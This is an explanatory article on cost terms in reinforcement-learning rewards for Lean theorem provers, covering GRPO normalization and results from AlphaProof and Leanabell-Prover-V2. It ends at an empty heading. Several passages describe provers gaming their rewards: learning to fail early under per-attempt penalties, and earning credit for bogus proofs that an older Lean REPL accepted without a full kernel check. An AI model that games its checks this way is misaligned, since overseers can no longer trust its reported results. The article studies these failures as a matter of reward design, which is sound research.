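# Penalties for long proofs, many tactics and slow checking in the training of AI theorem provers

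## How a formal proof is written, checked and rewarded

A proof assistant is a program that mechanically checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Lean and Isabelle are widely used examples. Human experts once wrote nearly all such proofs, but AI models called provers now write many of them. Provers learn largely by reinforcement learning. A prover makes many attempts at a theorem, the proof assistant accepts or rejects each one, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. The usual reward depends only on acceptance, but some developers also subtract an amount, called a cost term, for proofs that are long, use many steps, take long to check or follow pages of preliminary reasoning. The cost term's effect on the proofs depends on how Lean turns a few lines of text into something it can check.

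### From source text to kernel

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, print a proof short enough to follow from end to end. It answers a school exercise: move the line y = −3x + 5 down by 3 units and show that the result is y = −3x + 2. With the names changed, the Lean text is:

```lean
theorem line_down (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hf : f = fun t => -3 * t + 5) :
    ∀ t, f t - 3 = -3 * t + 2 := by
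  intro t
  rw [hf]
  ring
```

The first two lines state the theorem. `f` is a function on the real numbers, `hf` is the hypothesis that f sends t to −3t + 5, and the claim is that f(t) − 3 = −3t + 2 for every t. The word `by` opens a proof by tactics. A tactic is a command that transforms or closes the current goal. A goal is a statement still to be proved, together with the hypotheses available for proving it.

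`intro t` fixes an arbitrary real number t, which leaves the goal f(t) − 3 = −3t + 2. `rw [hf]` uses the hypothesis to replace f(t) with its formula, so the goal becomes (−3t + 5) − 3 = −3t + 2. This equation follows from the ordinary laws of addition and multiplication, so `ring` can prove it, and no goals remain.

According to the *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter of the Lean Language Reference, the official manual, Lean parses the text of a proof into a syntax tree, expands any abbreviations, elaborates the result into a much simpler core language, and sends it to a small program, the kernel, for checking. The tactics run during elaboration and build a proof term, the complete low-level proof object.

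*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an unfinished proof as a term with holes, one for each open goal. At the word `by`, the whole proof is a single hole. `intro t` fills it with a function that takes t as input and has a new hole as its body. `rw [hf]` fills that hole with an expression that converts any proof of the rewritten goal into a proof of the original goal, leaving a new hole for the proof of the rewritten goal. `ring` fills this last hole with a derivation it constructs from algebraic laws.

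The kernel then checks that the finished term is a proof of the stated theorem. It runs no tactics and does no searching. Lean must infer anything the writer left implicit before passing the term to the kernel. Because the kernel checks the finished term, Lean's users don't need to trust its tactics. If a bug in `ring` produced a faulty term, the kernel would reject it, and the worst outcome, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, would be a confusing error message.

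It also means that the size of the text is a poor guide to the size of the proof. `intro t` adds one layer to the term, while `ring`, which is shorter to type, generates a whole algebraic derivation. Commands that search or compute like this are called automation tactics. Others are `simp_all`, `nlinarith` and `omega` in Lean, and `metis` in Isabelle. Ji and colleagues note that a powerful tactic such as `ring`, `simp` or `linarith` can replace dozens of manual steps. The number of tactics in a proof also depends on how they are counted. Lean's record of the three-line proof has four tactic entries, because the rewrite with `hf` appears once as part of the `rw` command and once by itself.

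Most Lean proofs also depend on Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics. It supplies `ring` and, by Kripner and Straka's count, more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs. Its contributors change it continually, so a proof that passes today can fail with next month's version.

Automation can run for a long time before it succeeds or fails, so users set limits. Lean measures work in heartbeats, which count small memory allocations. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Timing*, time limits based on heartbeats vary less from one computer to another. People who train provers usually add a timeout in seconds. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, gave Lean 15 seconds. An attempt that exceeds the timeout is scored as a failure, even if Lean would have accepted the proof a moment later.

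### Pass or fail

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) describes the standard reward in its simplest form, which is 1 if the text proves the theorem and 0 if it does not. This reward gives no credit for partial progress or elegance.

To learn from such a reward, a prover needs several attempts at the same theorem. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used training method, samples a group of attempts, scores each one, and compares each score with the group's average. If Lean accepts two attempts out of eight, the average reward is 0.25, so each accepted proof scores 0.75 above average and each rejected one 0.25 below. GRPO rescales these differences by the spread of scores in the group, then adjusts the prover (called the policy in reinforcement learning) to make the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all eight attempts pass or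 all eight fail, every difference is zero and the prover learns nothing from that theorem.

Under this scheme, two accepted proofs in the same group get the same credit, even if one has three lines and the other has three thousand.

Researchers usually report a prover's strength as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. This figure depends heavily on k. A prover with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt at a problem will solve it within 32 attempts about 81% of the time. Training can also raise pass@k for some values of k and lower it for others. He and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO raised their prover's success rate substantially for up to 16 attempts, but lowered it below the starting model's when both had hundreds of attempts. The training had reinforced proofs that were already likely and did little to reinforce rare correct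 ones. A penalty that seems harmless at pass@1 could therefore still narrow the range of proofs a prover can find.

This research often uses two benchmarks, miniF2F and PutnamBench. miniF2F has 488 formal problems from mathematical olympiads and from school and undergraduate courses, split evenly into validation and test sets. PutnamBench has formalized problems from the Putnam competition, a hard annual contest for undergraduates in North America. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes ByteDance's prover of July 2025, which proved 99.6% of the miniF2F test problems and 331 of the 657 problems then in PutnamBench. At least on miniF2F, the pass rate no longer distinguishes strong provers, though provers with equal scores can produce enormously different proofs.

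### Why anyone adds a cost term

ByteDance trained Seed-Prover with the pass/fail reward and a formatting penalty that encouraged it to state lemmas (intermediate results) before the main theorem. The reward did not penalize length. Seed-Prover later proved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Its Lean proof of problem 1 was 4,357 lines long. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that this proof has 16 times as many characters as its informal counterpart.

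Some of that ratio arises because Lean requires steps that an informal proof skips. But a good deal of the length in such proofs is unnecessary. When Gu and colleagues trained a separate model to shorten finished proofs, it cut three of the four Seed-Prover olympiad proofs they tried by more than half. They attribute the excess to rewarding only correctness, which leads provers to write proofs that are convoluted, padded with redundant steps, or dependent on heavy automation where a simple step would do.

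Kripner and Straka give a smaller example of padding. During training, their prover had to show that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) for complex x. It found a proof of 30 tactics, most of them single rewrites that shuffle terms, swap signs or undo an earlier rewrite. A pruning program removed 27 of them and left a valid proof that moves everything to one side, normalizes the algebra with `ring_nf` and finishes with `norm_num`. The prover produced the longer proof even though its reward already fell with the depth of the proof, meaning the longest chain of tactics from the statement to a closed goal. Such a penalty favors the shorter proof, but the prover can still find the longer one first.

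Gu and colleagues want shorter proofs partly because people can't easily learn from long ones. A 4,000-line Lean proof can establish that a theorem is true without helping a mathematician understand why. They also want better training data, since developers train new provers on the output of older ones, and convoluted examples may make it harder for a model to learn. In a preliminary test, Gu and colleagues trained the same base model on shortened and on unshortened proofs, and the shortened set gave a modest 2% improvement on miniF2F.

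The remaining motive is to reduce checking time. This matters for a library like Mathlib, where a slow proof delays everyone who compiles it, and also during training. He et al. sampled 32 attempts for each of 9,600 theorems, or 307,200 proofs to check in a single pass through their data. If every proof ran up to a 15-second timeout, checking them one at a time would take 53 days.

Developers can attach a charge to any of four quantities, and none of them is quite the thing that the motives call for:

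- Source length is the size of the proof as written, in tokens, characters or lines. The unit matters. Gu and colleagues count tokens with a Lean-specific tokenizer that ignores comments and line breaks and does not penalize long names. Under a plain character count, a prover could cut its costs by deleting comments and renaming every hypothesis to a single letter, which makes a proof harder to read.
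- Tactic count is the number of steps, with the ambiguity about nested tactics that the three-line proof already shows.
- Checking time covers elaboration and the kernel's check together, in seconds or heartbeats. For a proof built on automation, most of the searching falls within elaboration.
- Reasoning text is the informal working that a prover writes before or between pieces of formal proof. It is no part of the proof that the kernel checks. A charge on it makes each attempt cheaper to generate, and any effect on the proof is indirect, through how well the prover has thought the problem over.

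### Three suspected side effects

The most obvious worry is that penalties may encourage opaque automation. If every tactic carries the same penalty, one `simp_all` is penalized less than ten named rewrites, though only the rewrites let a reader see which facts the proof uses. Penalties cannot be the only cause, since Gu and colleagues list needlessly strong automation among the faults of provers trained on correctness alone. Whether penalties make the problem worse is an open question.

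Provers may also drift toward proofs that barely fit their resource limits. Packing more work into fewer tactics can make each tactic slower, and under a 15-second timeout a proof that takes 14 seconds passes just as well as one that takes a tenth of a second. Mathlib's maintainers have seen this problem with human contributors. Morrison (2023), in *let's not crank maxHeartbeats as low as possible*, asked colleagues to stop setting heartbeat limits as tightly as they could, because a small change earlier in the library would push a proof over its limit and give someone else an error far from the file they were editing.

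Some provers call Lean in the middle of their reasoning to test a draft, and a penalty on time or text may lead them to call it less often. More seriously, a prover may find proofs that pass only because part of the checking is missing. Kripner and Straka ran into this with the Lean REPL, a program that lets other software send tactics to Lean and read back the result. An older version did not send the kernel the terms that tactics built, and it accepted 12 incorrect proofs that their prover produced for miniF2F validation problems. One of these concluded, correctly, that a certain equation has the solution x = 47/24, but the proof had a gap, and a full run of Lean rejected it.

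A plain pass/fail reward would have credited the 12 proofs too, so that failure did not depend on a length penalty. A penalty for depth strengthens the incentive to produce bogus proofs, since one three tactics deep then scores higher than a sound proof ten tactics deep. An update to the REPL in April 2025 closed the gap by checking the full proof term after every tactic. Kripner and Straka found that this fix also rejected some valid proofs that split into branches, and that its running time grew with the square of the proof's length. They instead check only the piece that each tactic adds, then recheck every finished proof separately in Lean.

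## How a cost term changes what the prover is paid to do

A penalty's effect depends on how the developer combines it with the pass/fail reward. Let c be 1 if Lean accepts the attempt and 0 otherwise. Let n be the attempt's size in whatever unit the developer penalizes, such as tactics, tokens or seconds, and let λ be the penalty per unit. The pass/fail reward is R = c. Developers include n in the reward in six main ways, which differ most in how they treat failed attempts.

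| Form | Reward | What a failed attempt gets |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per step | −λ for each tactic until the proof is complete | −λ for every tactic it tried |
| Charge on every attempt | R = c − λn | −λn, so a short failure scores higher than a long one |
| Gated penalty | R = c(1 − λn) | 0, whatever its length |
| Relative saving | R = c(N − n)/N, where N is the size of a reference proof | 0, the same as handing back the reference proof |
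| Hard limit | R = c if n ≤ L, otherwise 0 | 0, and so does a valid proof over the limit L |
| Tie-break | No charge; training uses only the smallest accepted proof | Nothing, because it never enters the training data |

### When failing early pays

When a prover sends the proof assistant one tactic at a time, training can penalize each step. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean, is penalized one unit per step, and *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (Cosler, Cremers and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same penalty for Tamarin, a tool that proves security properties of communication protocols. A search usually ends when it finds a proof or reaches its step limit. If the limit is T steps, the penalty for a failure is λT, at least as large as the penalty for any proof found within the limit, so the prover gains nothing by failing early.

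When a proof splits into cases, Cosler and colleagues' system gives the split the value of its hardest remaining case. The per-step penalty therefore depends on the longest branch, and a proof with five equally long cases is penalized no more than a proof of one of them. The system found shorter proofs than both Tamarin's standard search and heuristics written by experts. The penalty may not be the only reason, since the standard search always takes the top-ranked step, while the new system explores alternatives.

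A prover that writes whole proofs can stop at any point, so if every attempt is penalized for its tactics, stopping early can score higher than finishing a long valid proof. With a penalty of λ per tactic, a success with n tactics gets 1 − λn and a failure with m tactics gets −λm, so the failure scores higher whenever λ(n − m) > 1. At λ = 0.01, a valid proof of 120 tactics gets −0.2, while a one-tactic failure gets −0.01.

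A developer can rule out that particular absurdity by capping the total charge below 1. The cap does not remove the incentive to give up, because the prover has to choose its approach before it knows whether the attempt will work. Suppose a serious attempt takes n tactics and succeeds with probability p. Its expected reward is p − λn. Giving up after m tactics gets −λm for certain, which is better whenever

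λ > p / (n − m).

Suppose a successful proof earns a reward of 1, and the prover can either attempt a 20-tactic proof with a 5% chance of success or give up after one tactic. Giving up has the higher expected reward once the penalty per tactic exceeds 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. At a penalty of 0.01 per tactic, the attempt scores −0.15 on average and giving up scores −0.01. As the penalty rises, it first discourages serious work on the hardest theorems, where a rare success would teach the prover most.

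A gated penalty removes this incentive as long as λn stays below 1, because every accepted proof then gets more than 0 and every failure gets 0. At 0.01 per tactic, λn reaches 1 at 100 tactics, so the penalty needs a cap or must grow more slowly for long proofs. He and colleagues used a similar reward for another purpose, and theirs always scored accepted proofs above failures. They multiplied the reward for an accepted proof by a factor that reduced it by at most a quarter, depending on how probable the proof already was, and left failures at 0.

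The relative saving needs a reference proof, so it suits models that rewrite finished proofs, such as Gu and colleagues' ProofOptimizer. This measure puts long and short proofs on the same scale, since halving a proof gives a reward of 0.5 whether it began with 20 tactics or 2,000. A valid rewrite that is longer than the reference gets a negative reward, lower than the reward for a failure, unless the developer sets a floor of 0.

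A hard limit gives the prover no incentive to shorten proofs that already fit within it. *DLER* (2025), which deals with the length of reasoning text, describes the simplest case as a truncation penalty, which gives zero reward to any response beyond a set length. When length is used only to break ties, a saving in length can't make up for a failure.

### A long proof against a single shot

Gating deals with surrender, but it still lets a prover trade reliability for brevity. Suppose that a prover can attack a theorem in two ways. A structured proof of 20 tactics succeeds with probability 0.6, and a single call to an automation tactic succeeds with probability 0.5. Under the pass/fail reward the structured proof is the better choice. With a gated charge of 0.01 per tactic, the expected rewards are

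- structured proof: 0.6 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.48
- automation call: 0.5 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.495

and the less reliable method wins.

In general, let the structured proof succeed with probability p at a cost of n tactics, and the short one with the lower probability q at the lower cost of m tactics. The short one has the higher expected reward when q(1 − λm) > p(1 − λn). Collecting the terms in λ gives

λ > (p − q) / (pn − qm).

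The numerator is the reliability that the prover gives up. The denominator is the average number of tactics it no longer pays for, and it uses pn and qm because a gated penalty charges only for successes. In the example this is 0.1/(12 − 0.5), so the preference flips at a charge of about 0.0087 per tactic. With a charge on every attempt the condition becomes λ > (p − q)/(n − m), and the flip comes sooner, at 0.1/19 or about 0.0053, because the structured approach now also pays for its failures. (This assumes that failed attempts are as long as successful ones.)

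A per-tactic penalty puts longer proofs at a greater disadvantage. At 0.01 per tactic, an automation call has a higher expected reward than a 20-tactic proof if its success rate is at least about 81% of that proof's. Against a 50-tactic proof, it needs only about 51%. A structured proof that rarely fails is less vulnerable. If it succeeded 90% of the time instead of 60%, the penalty would have to reach about 0.023 per tactic before the automation call had the higher expected reward.

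How much this matters depends on what the 0.5 success rate means. An automation tactic normally gives the same result every time it is run on the same goal, so a rate of 0.5 would usually mean that the call works on half of the theorems and never on the rest. A prover that always made the call would then solve 50% of the theorems however many attempts it had, while one that wrote structured proofs, with an independent 0.6 chance of success on each attempt, would solve about 99% within five attempts. The reward doesn't reflect this difference because it scores each attempt separately.

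But a prover that can predict from the goal whether the automation will work doesn't have to take that risk. It can call the automation where it will succeed, for a reward of 0.99, and write the structured proof elsewhere, for 0.48 instead of a certain 0. The penalty does harm only on theorems where the prover can't make this prediction, and it may even help the prover learn to make it, by encouraging it to try the call.

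The same example gives different results under the other forms of the cost term. A hard limit of 20 tactics preserves the structured proof's advantage, while a limit of 19 removes it. Rewarding the relative saving encourages much more risk-taking, because validity alone earns nothing. Removing two tactics from a 20-tactic reference, with no risk, earns 0.1. Replacing the whole proof with one automation call earns 0.95 if it works, so an 11% chance of success is enough to make it the better choice. This is reasonable for a model that shortens finished proofs, because the original proof remains if a rewrite fails, but a prover working on an unproved theorem has no such fallback.

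All of these calculations count `simp_all` the same as a single rewrite. When developing Leanabell-Prover-V2, Ji and colleagues tried scoring tactics by power as well as number, but saw no obvious improvement.

### How GRPO cancels the price

Because GRPO rescales rewards, a developer sometimes can't limit the damage by choosing a small λ, even when expected rewards imply otherwise. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. The result, called the attempt's advantage, determines how hard training pushes toward or away from that attempt.

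Consider a group in which every attempt succeeds, under a gated penalty. Attempt i gets 1 − λnᵢ. The group's average is 1 − λn̄, where n̄ is the average number of tactics, so the difference is −λ(nᵢ − n̄). If σ is the standard deviation of the tactic counts, the standard deviation of the rewards is λσ. The advantage is therefore

Aᵢ = −λ(nᵢ − n̄) / (λσ) = −(nᵢ − n̄) / σ.

The price has dropped out. Here is a group of four accepted proofs at two prices, one a thousand times the other:

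| | Proof 1 | Proof 2 | Proof 3 | Proof 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Reward at λ = 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Reward at λ = 0.00001 | 0.99996 | 0.99992 | 0.99988 | 0.99984 |
| GRPO advantage at either price | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Mean subtracted only, λ = 0.01 | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Mean subtracted only, λ = 0.00001 | +0.00006 | +0.00002 | −0.00002 | −0.00006 |

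For comparison, in a group of four with two passes, two failures and no penalty, the advantages are +1 for the passes and −1 for the failures. So a length difference that changes the reward by 0.01% produces a stronger training signal than the difference between a valid proof and an invalid one.

Subtracting only the mean avoids this, so the developer's choice of λ again affects how strongly training favors shorter proofs. The half-solved group then has advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. The largest push for length is about an eighth as strong as these at the higher λ and about one eight-thousandth as strong at the lower λ.

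Uneven groups can produce more extreme advantages. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, shows that if all the rewards in a group of N are equal except for one that is slightly lower, the lower one has an advantage of −√(N − 1), however small the gap. If eleven accepted proofs have five tactics and a twelfth has six, the twelfth has an advantage of −3.32, so training pushes against it more than three times as hard as it would push against a failure in a group where half the attempts succeed.

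The cancellation holds only when the small term accounts for nearly all of the spread in the group's rewards. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) states this condition and uses the same algebra to prove the cancellation for groups in which every attempt fails. The cancellation is also inexact because GRPO software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With the value Wang gives, 0.000001, the advantages at the lower penalty rate in the table would shrink by only about 2%.

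Wang also tested the prediction on agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agents received a small extra reward, weighted at 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, for predicting what they would observe next. The extra term produced advantages of about the same size at each weight, and task success fell to 1% or less every time. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of training without the extra reward.

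A strong push toward brevity in groups where every proof is valid can create a habit that spreads to harder theorems. This is partly self-correcting, because once short attempts begin to fail, the difference between passing and failing accounts for most of the spread in the group's rewards. A single failure among eight otherwise similar attempts has an advantage of about −2.65.

This correction isn't always enough. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a small model on informal mathematics with a bonus for short correct answers and no length penalty on wrong ones. In one of two runs, answers became 59% shorter and accuracy fell from 88.8% to 84.4%. In the other, accuracy fell below 60%. They attribute the larger drop to advantages that grow without bound as the answers in a group approach the same length, but standard GRPO rules that out because the squared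 advantages in a group average 1, so none can exceed √15, or about 3.9, in their groups of 16. A likelier explanation is that the pressure to shorten answers never weakens, because ever smaller differences in length keep producing full-sized advantages as the lengths converge.

Groups with a few failures have a milder version of the problem. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes groups where 15 of 16 answers are correct and a longer correct answer can get a negative advantage. Suppose 15 of 16 proof attempts are accepted and average 10 tactics, with a gated penalty of 0.01 per tactic. The average reward over all 16 is 0.84, so an accepted proof of 17 tactics, with a reward of 0.83, is below average and training makes it less likely. If only eight had passed, with the same average length, the average reward would be 0.45, and an accepted proof would need more than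 55 tactics to fall below it. The same penalty therefore discourages long proofs more strongly as a prover improves.

A steep length penalty can give a correct answer a negative advantage even when half the group is correct. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct answers, whose rewards after the penalty are 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and three wrong answers with rewards of 0. The penalty lowers the third correct answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17. Subtracting only the mean would still leave that advantage slightly negative, since 0.2 is below the average of 0.255, so only a smaller penalty would fix the problem.

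### Groups in which every attempt fails

With a gated penalty, as with the plain pass/fail reward, the prover learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If every attempt is penalized for length, failures of different lengths receive different rewards. The same cancellation turns those differences into full-strength advantages, so training reinforces the shortest failure most.

*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) shows that a length penalty can quickly ruin a model's accuracy. Yu trained a small language model on grade-school word problems, with a penalty that grew with answer length up to a maximum of 0.3. This cap meant that every right answer still scored higher than every wrong one. Even so, average accuracy over four runs fell from about 0.72 to 0.08 within 40 training steps. Lowering the maximum penalty to 0.1 did not help, and raising it to 0.5 left the model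 writing answers one token long.

Yu calculates the advantages for a typical group of failed answers with rewards between −0.30 and −0.05. After division by the standard deviation, they reach about ±1.4, as large as in a group that mixes right and wrong answers. With only the mean subtracted, they reach about ±0.12, compared with ±0.7 in a mixed group. When Yu trained the model without the division, accuracy stayed at 0.72. A larger model on harder problems showed the same contrast, finishing at 0 with the division and 0.675 without it. The results without the division come from single runs, but the gaps are very large.

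None of these experiments used a proof assistant, and a collapse in Lean might look different, since a one-tactic proof sometimes works. But theorem proving certainly produces groups of attempts that all fail, which could lead to a collapse. In one pass through 9,600 theorems, He and colleagues' prover found no valid proof in 32 attempts for 1,740 of them, or 18%, even though they had mostly chosen theorems that an earlier search had proved. A penalty on every attempt would have trained the prover to fail more briefly in each of those groups. By contrast, Yu's larger model got over 90% of the word problems right before training, and at most one group in 32 consisted entirely of failures.

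Besides gating, developers have three main remedies. One is to discard, before adding the cost term, any group whose attempts all passed or all failed. He et al. did this with their own adjustment, so that it could never be the only thing distinguishing the attempts in a group. In Yu's experiment, ignoring such groups kept accuracy at about 0.75. But this also discards the fully solved groups, where shortening proofs is safest.

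The second remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) had already argued for this for a different reason, which is that dividing gives some questions more weight than others depending on their difficulty. The third, which *ViRA* analyzes, is to divide every advantage in a training batch by the same number. This controls the overall size of the updates and preserves the ratio the developer set between a length difference and a correctness difference.

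### Earlier ways of preferring short proofs

Researchers were looking for ways to favor short proofs before GRPO existed, mostly without penalizing length. *TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021) trained a prover for the proof assistant HOL4 with a reward that subtracted 0.1 only for steps that made no progress. A step that opened new subgoals received +0.1, and a step that solved a subgoal received +0.2. A complete proof received +5, or +15 for a theorem that the prover had seldom proved, and a failure received −5.

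A discount of 1% per step on later rewards penalized length indirectly. An extra step before the end of a proof lowered later rewards by up to 0.05 on an easier theorem and up to 0.15 on a harder one. Since a step that opened subgoals earned 0.1, a longer proof of an easier theorem could earn slightly more than a shorter one, as long as every step made progress. An attempt ended only with a proof or after 50 steps, so the prover could not fail early.

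Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, built a preference for shorter proofs into the search. They trained their Lean prover to estimate how many more tactics a goal would need by sorting it into one of 11 classes. One class was for goals that earlier searches had failed to prove, which counted as infinitely far from a proof, another was for proofs of more than 20 tactics, and the other nine divided up the shorter proofs. The search then worked first on the goals with the shortest estimated proofs. Polu and colleagues expected this to draw the system toward shorter proofs over repeated rounds of training, although the estimate was neither a reward nor an instruction to write a proof of a certain size.

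The measure of proof length did not lower the pass rate. On held-out Mathlib theorems, the prover solved 56.3% in a single attempt, compared with 55.6% when it estimated only whether a goal was provable. But the measure counted several tactics combined into one compound command as a single step, a loophole that later tactic counts share.

Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) give the clearest early example of using proof size as a tie-break, in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*. A single search often found several proofs of the same theorem, and they trained the prover only on the smallest. On Equations, their simple system for proving identities and inequalities with elementary rules, this raised the share of problems solved from 40.6% to 78.1%. On Metamath, a proof language with almost no automation, it raised the share of validation theorems proved from 61.2% to 65%.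 They ran each comparison only once, but training on the smallest proofs gave better results in every version they tried.

These results show that preferring short proofs can make a prover stronger, at least where there is little automation, as in Equations, where a shorter proof has to be more direct. When powerful tactics are available, even a tie-break shifts the training data toward automation. If a prover tries the structured proof and the automation call from the earlier example once each on 100 theorems, with independent chances of success, keeping every accepted proof yields about 60 structured proofs and 50 automation calls. Keeping only the proof with fewer tactics for each theorem yields about 50 automation calls and 30 structured proofs, so the share of automation rises from 45% to 63%. The 30 remaining structured proofs all come from theorems on which the automation call failed,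 so the prover still trains on examples of what to do when automation fails.

For Lean, Lample and colleagues measured a proof's size by the total processor time of its tactics instead of its number of steps, so 20 quick rewrites can count as smaller than one slow automation call. Their comparison did not include Lean, so the benefit they measured comes from counting steps in systems with weak automation.

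## Three published rewards and what training with them did

Google DeepMind, the Chinese technology company Kuaishou and Meta have each trained a model for Lean with a reward that depends on the size of the proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof and Kuaishou's Leanabell-Prover-V2 prove theorems, while Meta's ProofOptimizer shortens proofs that another model has written. Of the two provers, only Leanabell-Prover-V2 has a published comparison of training with and without the size term.

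### AlphaProof

AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time while searching a tree of possible continuations. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give it a reward of −1 for every tactic it applies, to encourage the shortest proof. The return from any point is the sum of the remaining rewards, so a goal that needs seven more tactics has a return of −7.

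When a tactic splits a goal into independent subgoals, AlphaProof, like Cosler and colleagues' system, counts only the longest branch, because it uses the lowest of the subgoals' returns. Suppose a tactic splits a theorem into three cases that take 6, 4 and 3 more tactics. The proof has 14 tactics, but its return is −7, with −1 for the split and −6 for the longest case.

Hubert and colleagues describe adding up the subgoals' returns as a natural alternative, which would minimize the total number of tactics. They chose the minimum return instead because it encourages the prover to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty. If a split leaves 12 tactics, dividing them six and six gives a return of −7, while dividing them eleven and one gives −12.

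This choice means that the reward does not penalize the number of branches. A tactic that splits a goal into ten cases of three tactics each leads to a proof of 31 tactics with a return of −4. A direct proof of five tactics has a return of −5, which is lower. The search still somewhat favors short proofs within each case, because it scores a continuation by the number of steps left in its own subgoal.

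The charge affects the prover only indirectly. AlphaProof's network has two outputs: a policy, which proposes tactics, and a value, which estimates the return. The policy learns by imitating the tactics in proofs that the search has found, long or short. Hubert and colleagues leave failed attempts out of the training data, so the charges from a failed search never reach the network. The value output learns to predict how many tactics the longest remaining branch will take. The search turns this estimate, V, into a score:

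Q = γ^(−V − 1)

In their supplement, Hubert and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so each tactic after the first lowers a continuation's score by about 1%. A continuation with one tactic left scores 1, one with ten left scores 0.91, and one with fifty left scores 0.61. The search favors continuations with high scores and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

Short proofs therefore enter the training data mainly because the search tends to reach them sooner. A search stops at the first proof it finds. A later attempt at the same theorem might find a shorter one, but AlphaProof rarely returns to a theorem it has proved 12 times in a row.

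AlphaProof also has a tie-break for when two tactics lead to the same state. It keeps one of them, favoring fewer characters and a shorter running time. The reward doesn't take either into account, and AlphaProof's published proofs contain many dense lines with several smaller proofs nested inside.

Training with a penalty of one per tactic still produced a very strong prover. AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest problem. With its largest computing budget, it proved 99.6% of the test problems in a corrected version of miniF2F and 56.1% of a held-out set from PutnamBench.

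It is unknown whether the penalty contributed to these results. Hubert and colleagues report no training run without it and none with summed returns. They also don't report average proof lengths, so there is no evidence that the penalty made the proofs shorter. The amount of computing required may be one reason for the missing comparisons, since the main training run took about 80,000 days of computing on Google's TPU chips.

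*LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026), a study of automatic proof shortening, lists AlphaProof among the provers that produce long proofs because their training rewards only success. This description omits AlphaProof's penalty for each tactic, although a proof with many branches can still be long despite the penalty.

### Leanabell-Prover-V2

Ji and colleagues made the comparison that is missing for AlphaProof, on a much smaller scale. They started with Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, a prover with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it to write a draft, read Lean's error messages and revise the draft. For reinforcement learning, they chose 3,800 theorems that the fine-tuned model had proved in one-eighth to one-half of its attempts. During training, the prover made 24 attempts at each theorem. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt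 fails but, like GRPO, divides by the standard deviation.

A rejected proof received a fixed reward for failure. An accepted proof received

R = R_success + λ₁ · (tactic count) + λ₂ · (automation level) + λ₃ · (goal reduction).

Ji and colleagues tested each of these gated terms separately, with a weight of 1.

The automation level is the average power of a proof's tactics, as rated in a fixed table. This term rewards the kind of proof that critics of opaque automation worry about. Because it is an average, a prover can also raise it by deleting hand-written steps without adding automation.

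Goal reduction measures the share of open goals that a tactic removes, with a minimum of 0. In the three-line proof about moving a line down, `intro t` and `rw [hf]` each leave one goal open and score 0, while `ring` closes the goal and scores 1. Splitting a goal into cases and stating an intermediate lemma also score 0, because both add goals. So the term gives no direct credit for the steps that organize a proof.

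The results on miniF2F, with 32 attempts per problem, were:

| Training | pass@32 | Problems solved, out of 244 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.1% | 154 |
| Pass/fail reward only | 68.4% | 167 |
| With tactic count | 69.2% | 169 |
| With automation level | 68.0% | 166 |
| With goal reduction | 67.2% | 164 |

Adding the tactic-count term to the reward raised the number of problems solved by two, while the automation term lowered it by one and the goal-reduction term lowered it by three. Ji and colleagues give a single score for each reward, without error bars, and differences this small could easily be chance. For other 7-billion-parameter provers, they list standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points with 32 attempts per problem. If the standard deviation between training runs is 0.7 points, distinguishing a gain of 0.8 points from no gain would take about six runs with each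 reward. Letting the prover revise its drafts up to three times instead of once, with no change to the reward, also raised its score from 68.4% to 69.2%.

It is also unclear whether the tactic-count term rewarded short proofs or long ones. Ji and colleagues write that fewer tactics often indicate more streamlined reasoning, but their formula adds the tactic count to the reward. If R_success is 1, an accepted proof of 20 tactics would earn 21 and one of 5 tactics would earn 6, so padding a proof would raise its reward. Suppose half of a group's attempts are accepted, averaging 10 tactics, and the failures earn 0. The group's average reward is then 5.5. An accepted proof of 4 tactics earns 5, which is below average, so training would make the prover less likely to produce it.

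Changing the sign does not give a sensible reward either. An accepted proof of n tactics would earn 1 − n, so every accepted proof with more than one tactic would score below a failure worth 0. A prover trained that way should have learned to fail, but this one solved 15 more problems than its starting model. Ji and colleagues may have rescaled the count without showing it in the formula, or they may have used the formula as printed. They don't report proof lengths from before and after training, which would help show which reward they used. Their experiment is therefore not evidence for or against penalizing long proofs.

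### ProofOptimizer

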